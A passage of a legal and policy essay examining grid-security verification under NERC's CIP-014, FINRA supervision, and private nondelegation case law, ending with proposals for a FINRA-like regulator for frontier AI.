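An owner first screens its substations using fixed rules. Any substation operating at 500 kilovolts or more is covered. One operating between 200 and 499 kilovolts is covered if it connects to at least three other stations and scores more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800, which is below the threshold, but a fifth line would raise its score to 3,500. The rules also cover a few sites that matter to nuclear plants or to certain operating limits.

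The next step requires judgment. For each substation that the screen catches, the owner must study what would happen if an attack put it out of service. A substation is critical if its loss could make the grid unstable, split it uncontrollably or cause cascading failures within an interconnection.

The answer depends on what the engineers assume. A study that assumes a mild spring day with every other line in service might show the grid surviving a loss that would cause a cascade on a hot afternoon with one line out for repair. The owner also has to decide how much equipment to assume the attack disables, since the grid can survive losing one transformer much more easily than losing a whole substation.

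An owner has some reason to prefer that the study identify no critical sites. If the study identifies one, the owner must evaluate the threats to it, write a security plan, have outsiders review the evaluation and the plan, and repeat the risk assessment at least every 30 months. If the study identifies none, the owner has no site to protect under the standard and need not repeat the assessment for 60 months. Trade associations told FERC that one medium-sized utility expected to pay contractors about $270,000 for the studies, verification and planning, excluding the security measures themselves.

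Before anyone had done the studies, FERC assumed in its estimate of the paperwork that only about 30 of the country's 357 registered transmission owners would have a critical site. This suggests that FERC expected most owners to answer "nothing critical", so an auditor who sees that answer has no immediate reason to suspect it.

### The outside verifier

FERC had suggested that NERC, a regional entity or a reliability coordinator (an organization that oversees grid operations across a wide area) might verify the owner's assessment. NERC's standard instead lets the owner choose any "unaffiliated third party" with suitable experience. The verifier cannot be a division of the owner, control the owner, be controlled by it or share a parent company with it.

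That definition covers corporate ownership but not ordinary business ties, so a consultant who already works for the owner and hopes for another contract can qualify. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs dams and power plants, wanted the standard to assign the job to the body that plans the owner's part of the grid. KCP&L, a Kansas City utility, suggested a list of approved verifiers. FERC saw some value in a list but ordered neither change, and it approved NERC's arrangement as an equally efficient and effective alternative to its own.

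The owner has 90 days to get the verification done. The verifier may recommend adding a substation to the list or removing one, and the owner has 60 days to follow the recommendation or "document the technical basis" for not doing so. Later, an outside reviewer with relevant experience examines the threat evaluation and the security plan under a similar rule.

An owner that rejects a recommendation must give a written, technically justifiable reason, and FERC said that failing to do so would violate the standard. When Reclamation asked for discretion to weigh costs and risks, FERC replied that the justification could include them, but that the document must contain enough objective evidence for someone else to judge whether the owner acted reasonably. FERC also expected verifiers to give reasons for their recommendations, and said that an owner might be justified in declining one that came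 without any.

Suppose a verifier recommends adding a substation because the owner's study ignored a nearby line that is often out of service in summer. The owner could answer with ten years of outage records showing that the line is almost always available. It could not just write that guards and a wall would cost $5 million.

This is stronger than a duty to consider advice, because the owner has to produce reasons that an engineer can check. But the owner keeps those reasons in its own file, and CIP-014 does not require it to tell NERC or FERC that it has overruled its verifier. They may not learn of the disagreement until an audit.

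Some utilities objected to having verifiers. NIPSCO, a northern Indiana utility, pointed out that under the cybersecurity standards owners classified their own equipment without outside review. FERC answered that those standards contain bright-line criteria, whereas CIP-014 leaves owners to develop their own analysis. On this reasoning, a firm needs more outside checking when the test it applies to itself is vaguer. The Tennessee Valley Authority argued that Congress had not provided for private verifiers with an enforcement role. FERC replied that the verifiers had no such role because they could not find a violation, compel an owner to comply or impose a penalty.

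### What FERC changed in Order No. 802

NERC's draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". NERC had added "widespread" to keep owners focused on threats to an interconnection rather than local trouble, but had not defined it. FERC worried that owners would read the word narrowly and leave important sites off their lists. Several utilities said the industry understood the term, but KCP&L, which had helped with the draft, agreed with FERC that it needed interpretation. FERC told NERC to remove the word or propose another fix within six months, and NERC removed it.

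FERC gave way on a more important point. Its March order had said that both the verifier and FERC should be able to add facilities to an owner's list or remove them. NERC left this out. In July 2014 FERC proposed requiring NERC to give this power to FERC and other government authorities. Most commenters objected. They questioned whether section 215 allowed FERC such an operational role and asked how an owner could get a fair hearing while the details stayed secret. FERC dropped the proposal and said it would rely on audits instead.

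Commenters disagreed about what an audit could achieve. NERC said that an owner would have to show that its method was "technically sound and reasonably designed" to identify the critical sites. If the analysis was "patently deficient" and the verifier had not corrected it, NERC or FERC could make the owner redo it with better assumptions. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines thought that an owner whose study missed a critical facility would have violated the standard, and that FERC could fine it daily until it complied.

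Under NERC's version, a respectable study can pass even if its answer is wrong, because the reviewer checks the method, whereas under the utilities' version the reviewer checks the answer itself, which is close to de novo review. FERC did not expressly choose between them, but it left the stricter one open when it refused a request from ITC, a transmission company, to confirm that a verified assessment would count as full compliance. FERC expected a properly verified list to comply in most cases, but said that verification cannot cure a failure to do the assessment correctly.

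ITC's request was understandable, because a company that hires a qualified expert and follows the advice wants to know it won't be fined. But a safe harbor would have made private verifiers' judgments final and given owners a reason to look for a lenient verifier. Without a safe harbor, an owner still has to worry that its verifier missed something.

### What later reviews found

In December 2022, gunfire at substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 Duke Energy customers. Later that month, attacks on substations in Washington State caused more than 14,000 outages, according to Utility Dive. FERC ordered NERC to study whether CIP-014 was still adequate. NERC's chief executive told FERC that the request was "entirely appropriate."

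CIP-014 addresses threats to an interconnection, and an outage can be very serious for one county without posing such a threat. These attacks therefore did not show that owners had applied the standard badly. NERC concluded in its 2023 report that the standard's screen still covered the right substations.

NERC was less satisfied with what owners did after the screen. According to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator, auditors had found that owners assessed risk inconsistently and that some could not supply adequate technical studies or justify their choices. NERC's *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement* describes continuing confusion in the industry about how to evaluate instability. FERC had removed the vague word "widespread", but "instability" was also hard to apply.

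Every owner's assessment was supposed to go through a verifier, so these findings are some evidence against relying on verification alone. Either the verifiers accepted weak studies or the owners rejected good advice and nobody noticed until an audit. The first was probably more common, since verifiers come from the same profession as the owners' engineers and worked from the same unclear standard. But the findings concern the quality of the studies and don't show that any owner left a truly critical substation unprotected.

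NERC responded by writing a more specific test. The proposed CIP-014-4 would require owners to document their method and run both steady-state and dynamic studies. A steady-state study calculates whether lines and voltages stay within their limits once the grid has settled after a loss. A dynamic study simulates the seconds immediately after the loss, when generators can fall out of step. An owner that ran only a steady-state study might conclude that the grid would be stable after a loss it would not actually survive.

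Owners would also have to consider facilities close together. The grid might withstand losing either of two neighboring substations but not both on the same night, and one group of attackers could reach both. Owners that share a facility would have to coordinate their work.

The verification requirements would stay substantively the same. NERC evidently concluded that verifiers needed clearer criteria, rather than more independence or power. Clearer criteria should help, because a verifier can hardly insist on a dynamic study when the standard does not mention one, but they do not address a verifier's incentive to keep a client happy.

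The proposal won 80 percent approval in its final ballot. According to IESO, NERC's board adopted it on June 17, 2026, and NERC filed it with FERC on July 28, more than three and a half years after FERC ordered the study. In Order No. 802, issued in 2014, FERC had said that it might ask for a more specific method if audits revealed problems. The revision follows that course, but it came much more slowly than the threat changed.

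### Who sees a secret assessment

A list of the substations whose destruction could cause a cascading failure would be very useful to an attacker, so FERC wanted such material kept confidential but still open to inspection by FERC, NERC and the regional entities. Owners must protect whatever they show a verifier, for example with a nondisclosure agreement. NERC's first version of the standard required owners to keep all evidence of compliance on their premises, so auditors had to travel to read it.

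No other NERC standard had such a provision. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Modification* (2022) explained that auditors could not make the visits during the pandemic and that the provision was hindering effective monitoring. NERC asked to remove it and to collect the evidence through its Secure Evidence Locker, an isolated computer system on its own premises. The system encrypts each company's files on arrival and keeps them separate from other companies' files. NERC staff review the files there, never extract them or back them up, and later destroy them.

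An owner can build its own locker if NERC approves the design. For especially sensitive material, including some CIP-014 evidence, it can also agree on another secure method with its auditor. RTO Insider's *Changes to CIP-014 Receive FERC Approval* (2022) reported that FERC approved the change in June 2022. The material could therefore be kept secret and still be inspected, but for several years the rule meant to protect it made it harder to check.

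The public still cannot see the assessments, which removes a check that mattered in the Nasdaq case. Christie and Schultz were able to expose the dealers' pricing convention because researchers had access to stock quotes. An outside engineer who suspected that owners were leaving critical substations off their lists could not see the lists. If the owner, the verifier and the auditor all make the same mistake, there may be nobody else who could find it.

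### "Reasonably designed"

FINRA's Rule 3110 addresses a different risk, that a brokerage's employees will break the rules. Each firm must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with the securities laws and FINRA's rules. The firm must write down its procedures, assign a supervisor to each registered person, review certain transactions and correspondence, and inspect its offices. Within these requirements, the firm decides how much supervision its business needs, which is much less for ten brokers selling mutual funds from one office than for an app with millions of customers.

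FINRA does not expect a firm's supervisory system to be perfect. Its predecessor, NASD, acknowledged in 1999 guidance that no system can guarantee compliance throughout a firm, but said that the system must be soundly formulated and designed. If a dishonest broker evades good controls, that does not prove the controls were unreasonable. But a poor system can itself violate the rule, even if none of the firm's employees did anything wrong.

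The first check is internal. FINRA Rule 3120 requires a firm to test its procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year, and Rule 3130 requires its chief executive to certify annually that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing those procedures. Neither rule requires an outside verifier. FINRA does require independent tests of a firm's controls against money laundering, but the firm's own employees can do them if they are sufficiently separate from the people who run those controls.

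FINRA also lets some firms use written risk assessments to decide which offices to inspect remotely instead of in person. Under this three-year pilot, which began in July 2024, a firm must first document its reasoning for each office, and it must send FINRA data on what its inspections find. FINRA can then compare the results of remote and in-person inspections across many firms. NERC cannot easily make a similar comparison for substations, because if a site is wrongly judged safe, the error may never be discovered.

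The case against Robinhood Financial shows how FINRA applies the phrase. In June 2021 FINRA fined the brokerage $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution, at the time FINRA's largest financial penalty. Two of the several charges concerned software that Robinhood relied on without adequate supervision.

Robinhood used automated programs to decide which customers could trade options, contracts on which inexperienced investors can lose money quickly. Its supervisors had only limited oversight of these programs. FINRA found that the programs often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical answers. Thousands of the approved customers failed the firm's own criteria or had warning signs in their accounts.

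The other was Robinhood's trading technology, which failed several times between 2018 and early 2021. In the worst outage, on March 2 and 3, 2020, customers could not trade while markets were moving sharply. FINRA, which has no rule requiring that an app never crash, objected that the brokerage had left its parent company to operate the technology without reasonably supervising that work.

In the options charge, FINRA looked at the method, the inputs and the results. Approvals that contradicted the firm's own criteria were enough to show that the process did not work, so FINRA did not have to decide whether options were suitable for any particular customer. But Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no hearing panel or court tested FINRA's view of what a reasonable system would have been, and neither did the SEC.

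### How deep each check goes

A reviewer can check only a firm's paperwork, examine the method or inputs behind its judgment, or test the conclusion. CIP-014 allows all of these, since the verifier can recommend a change to the list. But the standard does not say whether the verifier should rerun the owner's study or just read it. Idaho Power asked FERC to require a specific method and performance criteria for verification, but FERC saw no need for them. Verification could therefore range from weeks of work with the grid model to reading the report and signing it.

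| Check | Who chooses the checker | What it can test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of the list of critical substations | The owner | Method, inputs and conclusion, to a depth the standard does not fix | The owner and verifier, and auditors later |
| Outside review of the threat evaluation and security plan | The owner | Whether the evaluation and plan are sound | The owner and reviewer, and auditors later |
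| Audit by a regional entity, NERC or FERC | The regulators | Records, method and inputs, and possibly the conclusion | The owner and regulators |
| A brokerage's test of its own procedures | The brokerage | Whether the procedures work | Senior management, and FINRA on request |
| FINRA examination | FINRA | Design of the system and whether the firm follows it | The firm and regulators, and the public if FINRA imposes discipline |

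FINRA's test depends heavily on comparing a firm's design with its results, which examiners can do because customers complain, trades go wrong and apps crash often enough. Grid regulators have very little of this evidence, because no known physical attack has yet caused a cascading blackout in the United States. They have to judge an owner's assessment almost entirely from the study behind it, so the choice of verifier and the verifier's instructions matter far more than they would at a brokerage.

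## How much agency control the Constitution requires

Congress chose how closely the SEC and FERC supervise their private regulators, but the Constitution sets a minimum. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency govern but may not govern in its place. The Supreme Court established this rule in two cases about coal. Lower courts still disagree about how it applies when a private body writes rules and also investigates and punishes people.

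### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry bind the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half of the miners agreed on maximum working hours, every mine operator had to follow them. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. No government official had to approve the hours or the wages.

The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form". The private parties who set the terms often had interests opposed to those of the competitors they bound. For example, a large mine with modern machinery might willingly agree to a wage high enough to close a smaller one.

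Congress tried again in 1937, this time letting boards of producers propose minimum coal prices that a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the arrangement because the producers worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

The agency in *Carter Coal* had no say, while the commission in *Adkins* could rewrite anything the industry proposed. Most later arrangements fall between these two. The Court didn't say whether a commission that could only accept or reject a price would have had enough control.

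For decades this uncertainty caused FINRA's predecessor, NASD, little trouble. In *Todd & Co. v. SEC* (1977), the Third Circuit upheld NASD's role because the SEC could approve or disapprove its rules and had to reach its own decision on each violation and penalty. That reasoning works only if the SEC decides soon enough to help the firm.

### Why FINRA could not expel Alpine first

Timing was the main issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). Alpine, a brokerage in financial trouble, had replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel found that this and other charges were unreasonable and that Alpine had taken customers' securities. The panel ordered Alpine to stop charging the fees and expelled it from FINRA.

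Alpine appealed within FINRA, and the appeal put the expulsion on hold. The order to stop charging the fees took effect immediately, and Alpine did not ask the SEC to review it. FINRA later alleged that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times, collecting over $4 million. It opened an expedited proceeding to expel the firm at once, and Alpine asked a federal court to stop the proceeding.

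Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that FINRA is private. She saw no general problem with the SEC's usual de novo review of FINRA discipline. But an expulsion in an expedited proceeding takes effect as soon as FINRA issues and serves its decision, and the SEC can review it only afterwards.

A private club can ordinarily expel a member without exercising government power. FINRA's expulsions are different because federal law requires nearly every brokerage to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one, so an expelled firm has to stop trading. Alpine had no other business, so it would probably have closed before the SEC decided whether FINRA was right.

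FINRA answered that the SEC could suspend an expulsion during an appeal, and had once done so for Alpine within two business days. Millett thought this was probably not enough. Such a stay is not automatic, and the SEC had taken two weeks to decide one request and three months to decide another. The firm must also show, among other things, a strong likelihood of winning its appeal. Even if the SEC grants a stay, it has decided only to delay the expulsion, whereas the doctrine requires a government body that can approve, disapprove or modify the private body's decision.

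The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review, but it let the expedited proceeding continue. FINRA can return a fine, withdraw a censure or lift a cease-and-desist order if the SEC later disagrees, so the SEC can review most sanctions after they take effect.

Alpine also argued that merely appearing before an unlawfully appointed FINRA hearing officer would harm it irreparably. It relied on *Axon v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding as "a here-and-now injury". The majority replied that *Axon* decided when someone may bring such a claim in federal court and did not require courts to halt the proceeding in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's own precedents held that courts need not do so.

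The ruling is limited. It was a preliminary judgment on a thin record, and Millett acknowledged that later evidence might show that SEC stays work well enough. The court did not question FINRA's power to carry out an expulsion that the SEC has affirmed. It also suggested that barring an individual may be different from expelling a firm, because a person can take other work during the appeal. The ruling therefore might not have helped Frank Black, who waited four and a half years for the SEC to lift his lifetime bar.

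FINRA could probably fix the problem by delaying its expedited expulsions while the SEC reviews them, as it already does with most fines and suspensions. It would then have to rely on the SEC to act quickly against a firm that was still harming customers.

### Where Judge Walker disagreed

Judge Justin Walker agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine on its own, but he would have stopped the whole proceeding. In his view, FINRA exercises significant executive power long before it imposes a sanction. It can open an investigation, demand documents, make a brokerage's employees testify under oath and decide whether to bring charges, all without asking the SEC.

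He gave the example of a company that FINRA has investigated for six years. The company agrees to pay a fine and waives SEC review to stay in business. The settlement is final, and no government official has taken part at any stage. This is a real weakness in the argument that SEC review cures any constitutional problem, since a firm that cannot afford to continue a case may never reach the SEC.

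Walker distinguished investigations from rulemaking. A private body's draft rule has no effect until the agency approves it, so a single review at the end can be enough. An investigation imposes burdens from the start that a later reversal cannot undo.

The majority replied that FINRA was enforcing only its own membership rules against Alpine, and that stock exchanges held hearings and fined members long before Congress regulated them. This reply is reasonably convincing for Alpine's case but less so for FINRA in general, because FINRA also enforces the federal securities laws and, as Walker noted, has claimed that its rules have the force of federal regulations.

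Alpine Securities (2025) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether FINRA's structure and "unfettered prosecutorial discretion" violate the Constitution. The Court declined to hear the case, which does not show whether it agrees with either opinion.

### The power to amend, and the horseracing cases

Walker drew on a dispute about horse racing. In 2020, Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. It could recommend changes but could not make them itself, except through a narrow power to issue temporary rules.

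In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* because the FTC did not write the rules, could not rewrite them and could not reject them over policy disagreements. The court contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking. District courts in Texas and Kentucky had upheld the same law earlier that year.

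Congress amended the law the following month to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. The courts of appeals that considered the new version agreed that it solved the rulemaking problem but disagreed about enforcement.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2023). It reasoned that the FTC could also use its new power to control enforcement, for example by requiring the authority to get permission before investigating someone. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in 2024 because Congress had assigned enforcement to the authority, and the FTC could not use a rule to rewrite the statute. It also thought that review at the end of a case came too late. The court did not decide whether FINRA has the same problem, though it distinguished the SEC's relationship with FINRA from the FTC's relationship with the authority.

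In *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the Eighth Circuit largely agreed with the Sixth. The court could not say that the law was invalid in every case, because the FTC had broad power to bring enforcement under its control. The ruling left open a later challenge by someone whose case the FTC had failed to supervise.

| | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the horseracing authority |
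|---|---|---|---|
| Test for approving a rule | Consistent with the Exchange Act | Just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest | Consistent with the horseracing law and FTC rules |
| Power to amend a rule | Yes, through its own rulemaking | No, but it can order NERC to submit a change | Very limited at first; broad since December 2022 |
| Do sanctions wait for the agency's review? | Fines and suspensions normally do; bars and expulsions do not | No, unless FERC orders a stay | No, unless the FTC orders a stay |

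FERC can remand a NERC standard but cannot rewrite it. If the Constitution requires a power to amend, FERC's oversight of NERC falls short, whereas the SEC has that power over FINRA. But the Fifth Circuit objected to an agency that could neither amend rules nor reject them as bad policy. FERC can reject a standard as bad policy and order NERC to produce another. *Todd* also supports FERC's arrangement, since the Third Circuit relied on the power to approve or disapprove rules and did not require a power to edit them.

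A court could still read *Adkins* more strictly, as listing the powers an agency must have, but I don't think this is the best reading. An agency that can keep a rule from taking effect for any good reason already has the final say over it, and FERC's power to order a replacement addresses the remaining worry that the private body might refuse to act. The "due weight" FERC must give NERC's expertise would become a constitutional problem only if it stopped FERC from rejecting a standard that FERC thought was wrong.

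### What *Consumers' Research* changed

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fund that subsidizes phone and internet service in places such as rural areas and schools. A private nonprofit administers the fund and estimates each quarter how much money the fund will need. The FCC uses these estimates to set the rate companies pay.

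The full Fifth Circuit had held the system unconstitutional, partly because the FCC appeared to accept the nonprofit's figures with little scrutiny. Under the FCC's rules, the figures count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan treated the nonprofit as an adviser, because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the figures.

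The Court considered whether the FCC had the power to overrule the nonprofit, even if it seldom did so. This helps private regulators whose rules the SEC or FERC nearly always approves, because they can argue that a high approval rate does not make them the real lawmakers.

*Consumers' Research* offers much less support for enforcement by private regulators. The nonprofit in that case estimated costs and did not decide whether a company could stay in business. Its estimates are much closer to the proposed coal prices in *Adkins* than to an expulsion by FINRA.

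A few days later, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' 2024 horseracing decisions and told both courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The order did not include the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Court gave no further explanation, so the order does not show which side of the enforcement dispute the Court preferred.

### The 2026 rulings on FINRA

Two district courts dismissed challenges to FINRA in the spring of 2026, for different reasons. In *Black v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a judge in the Western District of North Carolina ruled on March 24 that he no longer had jurisdiction over Black's claims. Under *Axon*, a district court can hear a structural challenge while there is still an unlawful proceeding to stop. The SEC had finished with Black's case eight days before the ruling, so his claims belonged in the Fourth Circuit, where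 his appeal was pending.

The judge nevertheless wrote that he found all of Walker's opinion in *Alpine* persuasive and that FINRA's arrangement "violates the Constitution." This suggests how some judges are thinking, but it has no legal force, because FINRA won the case and a court without jurisdiction cannot decide the merits.

Black may face another obstacle in the Fourth Circuit. The SEC held that he had forfeited his constitutional objections by raising them too late. Challengers often have this problem because agency proceedings may take years, and a legal theory may become popular only near the end.

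On April 23, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit by Alpine and its affiliate Scottsdale Capital Advisors. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the firms had not adequately pleaded most of their claims. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and held that FINRA is a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight. She said the firms would have to bring the eighth count, a demand for jury trials, directly in a court of appeals.

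Howell's ruling on the seven counts addresses their substance. When a court dismisses a claim as inadequately pleaded, it usually assumes the alleged facts are true and finds that they would not be a violation. Howell's ruling is therefore a stronger precedent for FINRA than *Black*, though neither binds other courts.

Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine planned to appeal the dismissal of its lawsuit. The dismissal puts Alpine's protection from expulsion in doubt, because the D.C. Circuit had granted it only while the lawsuit was pending. An appeal would let the court decide whether its preliminary view of expedited expulsions was right.

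Brokers also raise these arguments in FINRA's own proceedings. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a respondent asked for dismissal, a jury trial and recusal, arguing partly that FINRA's structure makes its adjudicators biased. A FINRA hearing officer is badly placed to decide whether that role is lawful, but a respondent who doesn't raise the argument there risks forfeiting it.

### Private body or government agency

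Private regulators can also be challenged under the Appointments Clause, which requires officials who exercise significant federal authority to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, with Senate confirmation for the most senior. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges are officers covered by the clause. FINRA's hearing officers do much the same work, but FINRA hires them. They take testimony, rule on evidence and enforce orders to produce documents, and FINRA's lawyer conceded in *Alpine* that they have the powers the Court relied on in *Lucia*.

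Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the result as a dilemma. If FINRA is private, Congress may have given it too much power, but if it is part of the government, its hearing officers may hold their jobs unlawfully. In what Walker called a "Goldilocks defense", FINRA says that the Appointments Clause does not apply because FINRA is a private corporation that the government neither created nor controls, and that SEC oversight satisfies the nondelegation doctrine.

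But the two halves of FINRA's defense are compatible, because a private contractor can work under close government supervision without becoming a government department. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board. FINRA's members and its own board choose its governors, so it fails an important part of that test.

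The Washington Legal Foundation argues in William Kielczewski's appeal that what FINRA does should matter more than its legal form. It notes that FINRA applies federal law at Congress's command and can take away a broker's livelihood, and that the SEC can change any of FINRA's rules. The foundation concludes that FINRA is a government agency with no lawfully appointed officers. This argument creates an odd incentive, because the SEC's control over FINRA's rules helps FINRA against nondelegation challenges but also becomes evidence that FINRA is part of the government.

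When the foundation filed its brief on July 22, 2026, the D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument in Kielczewski's case. The appeal could produce a more useful decision than *Alpine* did because the SEC has already issued a final order upholding his sanction, so the judges would not have to decide whether an emergency justified stopping FINRA midway. They could still avoid the constitutional question by deciding the case on other grounds.

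A win for Kielczewski might not end private regulation. The remedy in *Lucia* was a new hearing before a properly appointed official. The SEC could conceivably appoint FINRA's hearing officers, though the foundation's objection also covers FINRA's investigators and rule writers.

The jury-trial claim comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the accused has a Seventh Amendment right to a jury in federal court when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Brokers argue that the SEC should not be able to avoid juries by leaving the same kind of case to FINRA.

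If FINRA is private, it can answer a claim to a jury trial by arguing that the Seventh Amendment restricts only the government. It can add that its fines go to FINRA rather than the Treasury and that federal courts have limited its ability to collect them by lawsuit. But FINRA can expel a firm that does not pay promptly, so the fines are hardly voluntary. The jury-trial claim is probably strongest when FINRA fines someone for conduct that resembles ordinary fraud, and weaker when it disciplines someone for failing to supervise staff, which has no close equivalent in the old common-law courts.

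FINRA and the SEC have also objected to how brokers bring the claim. In *Black*, they argued that the lack of a jury is a procedural complaint that must wait for the ordinary appeal. The North Carolina judge disagreed and treated the claim as structural, while Howell sent it to the court of appeals. Neither judge decided whether a broker facing a FINRA fine is entitled to a jury.

In an earlier case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) called Walker's constitutional concerns "well-founded" but refused to stop a FINRA proceeding, because the broker who sued faced less severe and less immediate harm than Alpine did.

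### The president's control over the supervising agency

These arguments all depend on the agency overseeing the private body being accountable to someone. For ninety years, Congress could limit that accountability by barring the president from firing certain agencies' commissioners without good reason. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended this for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed it.

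President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner at the FTC, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-to-three majority that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues for penalties, and that the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise his power.

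Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) says that the ruling covers FERC's commissioners too. The ruling almost certainly covers the SEC's commissioners, since the SEC also makes rules, decides cases and sues for penalties. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court kept for-cause removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

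*Slaughter* strengthens one part of the defense of private regulators, because the nondelegation doctrine requires an accountable government supervisor and the SEC and FERC are now more directly accountable to an elected president. *Slaughter* also removes one of the layers of job protection that Walker counted between the president and a FINRA hearing officer, but the others remain. The SEC can remove FINRA's chief executive only for good cause, and a hearing officer whom the chief executive fires can appeal to a committee of FINRA's board.

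But the opinion also helps challengers. FINRA investigates, brings charges and decides cases, much like the FTC functions that Roberts called executive. The foundation warns that Congress could evade *Slaughter* by replacing agencies with nonprofits, such as a "Federal Trade Corporation" that could cancel a company's license to do business. FINRA's defenders don't have to accept that result, because a court could still strike down a weakly supervised nonprofit. But a new body that Congress openly designed to keep decisions away from the president would invite this objection.

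The Court left some room for other arrangements. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. An organization that tested products and published its findings would be in a safer constitutional position than one that could order a company to withdraw a product.

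*Slaughter* weakens the SEC and FERC as independent reviewers. The president can now fire a commissioner who rejects a private body's decision for technical reasons if the president disagrees with the rejection. The ABA Journal describes the FTC firings as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. The president may now find it harder to fire a private regulator's staff than the officials who supervise them.

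### What a lawful design needs

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that any version of FINRA for AI would be unlawful because FINRA itself is. Morgan also wrote the foundation's brief for Kielczewski. He may be right, but his conclusion goes well beyond what the courts of appeals have held. Under current precedent, Congress could probably create an AI standards body if it gave the supervising agency enough control at the right times.

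The agency should approve the body's rules before they bind anyone. It should be able to reject a rule for being unwise as well as for conflicting with the statute. *Consumers' Research* gives some support for treating the agency's silence as approval, but relying on that would be risky for a rule that could keep a model off the market. Congress could limit automatic approval to rules on fees and internal administration.

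Giving the agency power to amend the private body's rules would be prudent even if the Constitution does not require it. The Fifth Circuit objected when that power was missing, and Congress has already written language that satisfied the courts in the horseracing cases. The agency need not use the power often. FERC's power to demand a new standard might satisfy the Constitution, but there would be little reason to test that with a new body when one sentence in its statute could avoid the dispute.

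Sanctions that a developer cannot recover from should not take effect until the agency has reviewed the merits. If the standards body ordered a small company to stop offering its only model, the company might no longer exist by the time the agency reversed the order a year later. The body could return a fine, however. A large company with many products might also survive an order to stop offering one model, so the statute should not make the delay depend only on the type of sanction.

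Automatic delay would be dangerous if the model were helping someone attack a hospital's computers that day. The agency could instead issue the emergency order on the standards body's advice and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The agency would need staff who could understand the evidence within hours. Similarly, the court in *Alpine* pointed out that the SEC could bring its own case against the firm if the public needed protection sooner.

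These provisions would not satisfy Walker, who objects to private investigation and prosecution as such. To reduce the constitutional risk, Congress could require the agency to approve subpoenas, charges and settlements, or let the standards body inspect models while the agency brought all the cases. Either choice would slow the body down and give the agency more work. Congress could also have the agency appoint the body's board, as it did in 2002 for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors under the SEC. Congress made that board a nonprofit corporation outside the government, but in a 2010 Supreme Court case about its structure, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court upheld the SEC's power to appoint the members, struck down their extra protection from removal and let the board keep operating.

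## Proposals to supervise frontier AI through a private body

The idea of a FINRA for frontier AI reached the White House in about three months. Thomas proposed one in April 2026. In June, Google published a policy paper proposing a body modeled on FINRA's structure, called a "FARO". In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

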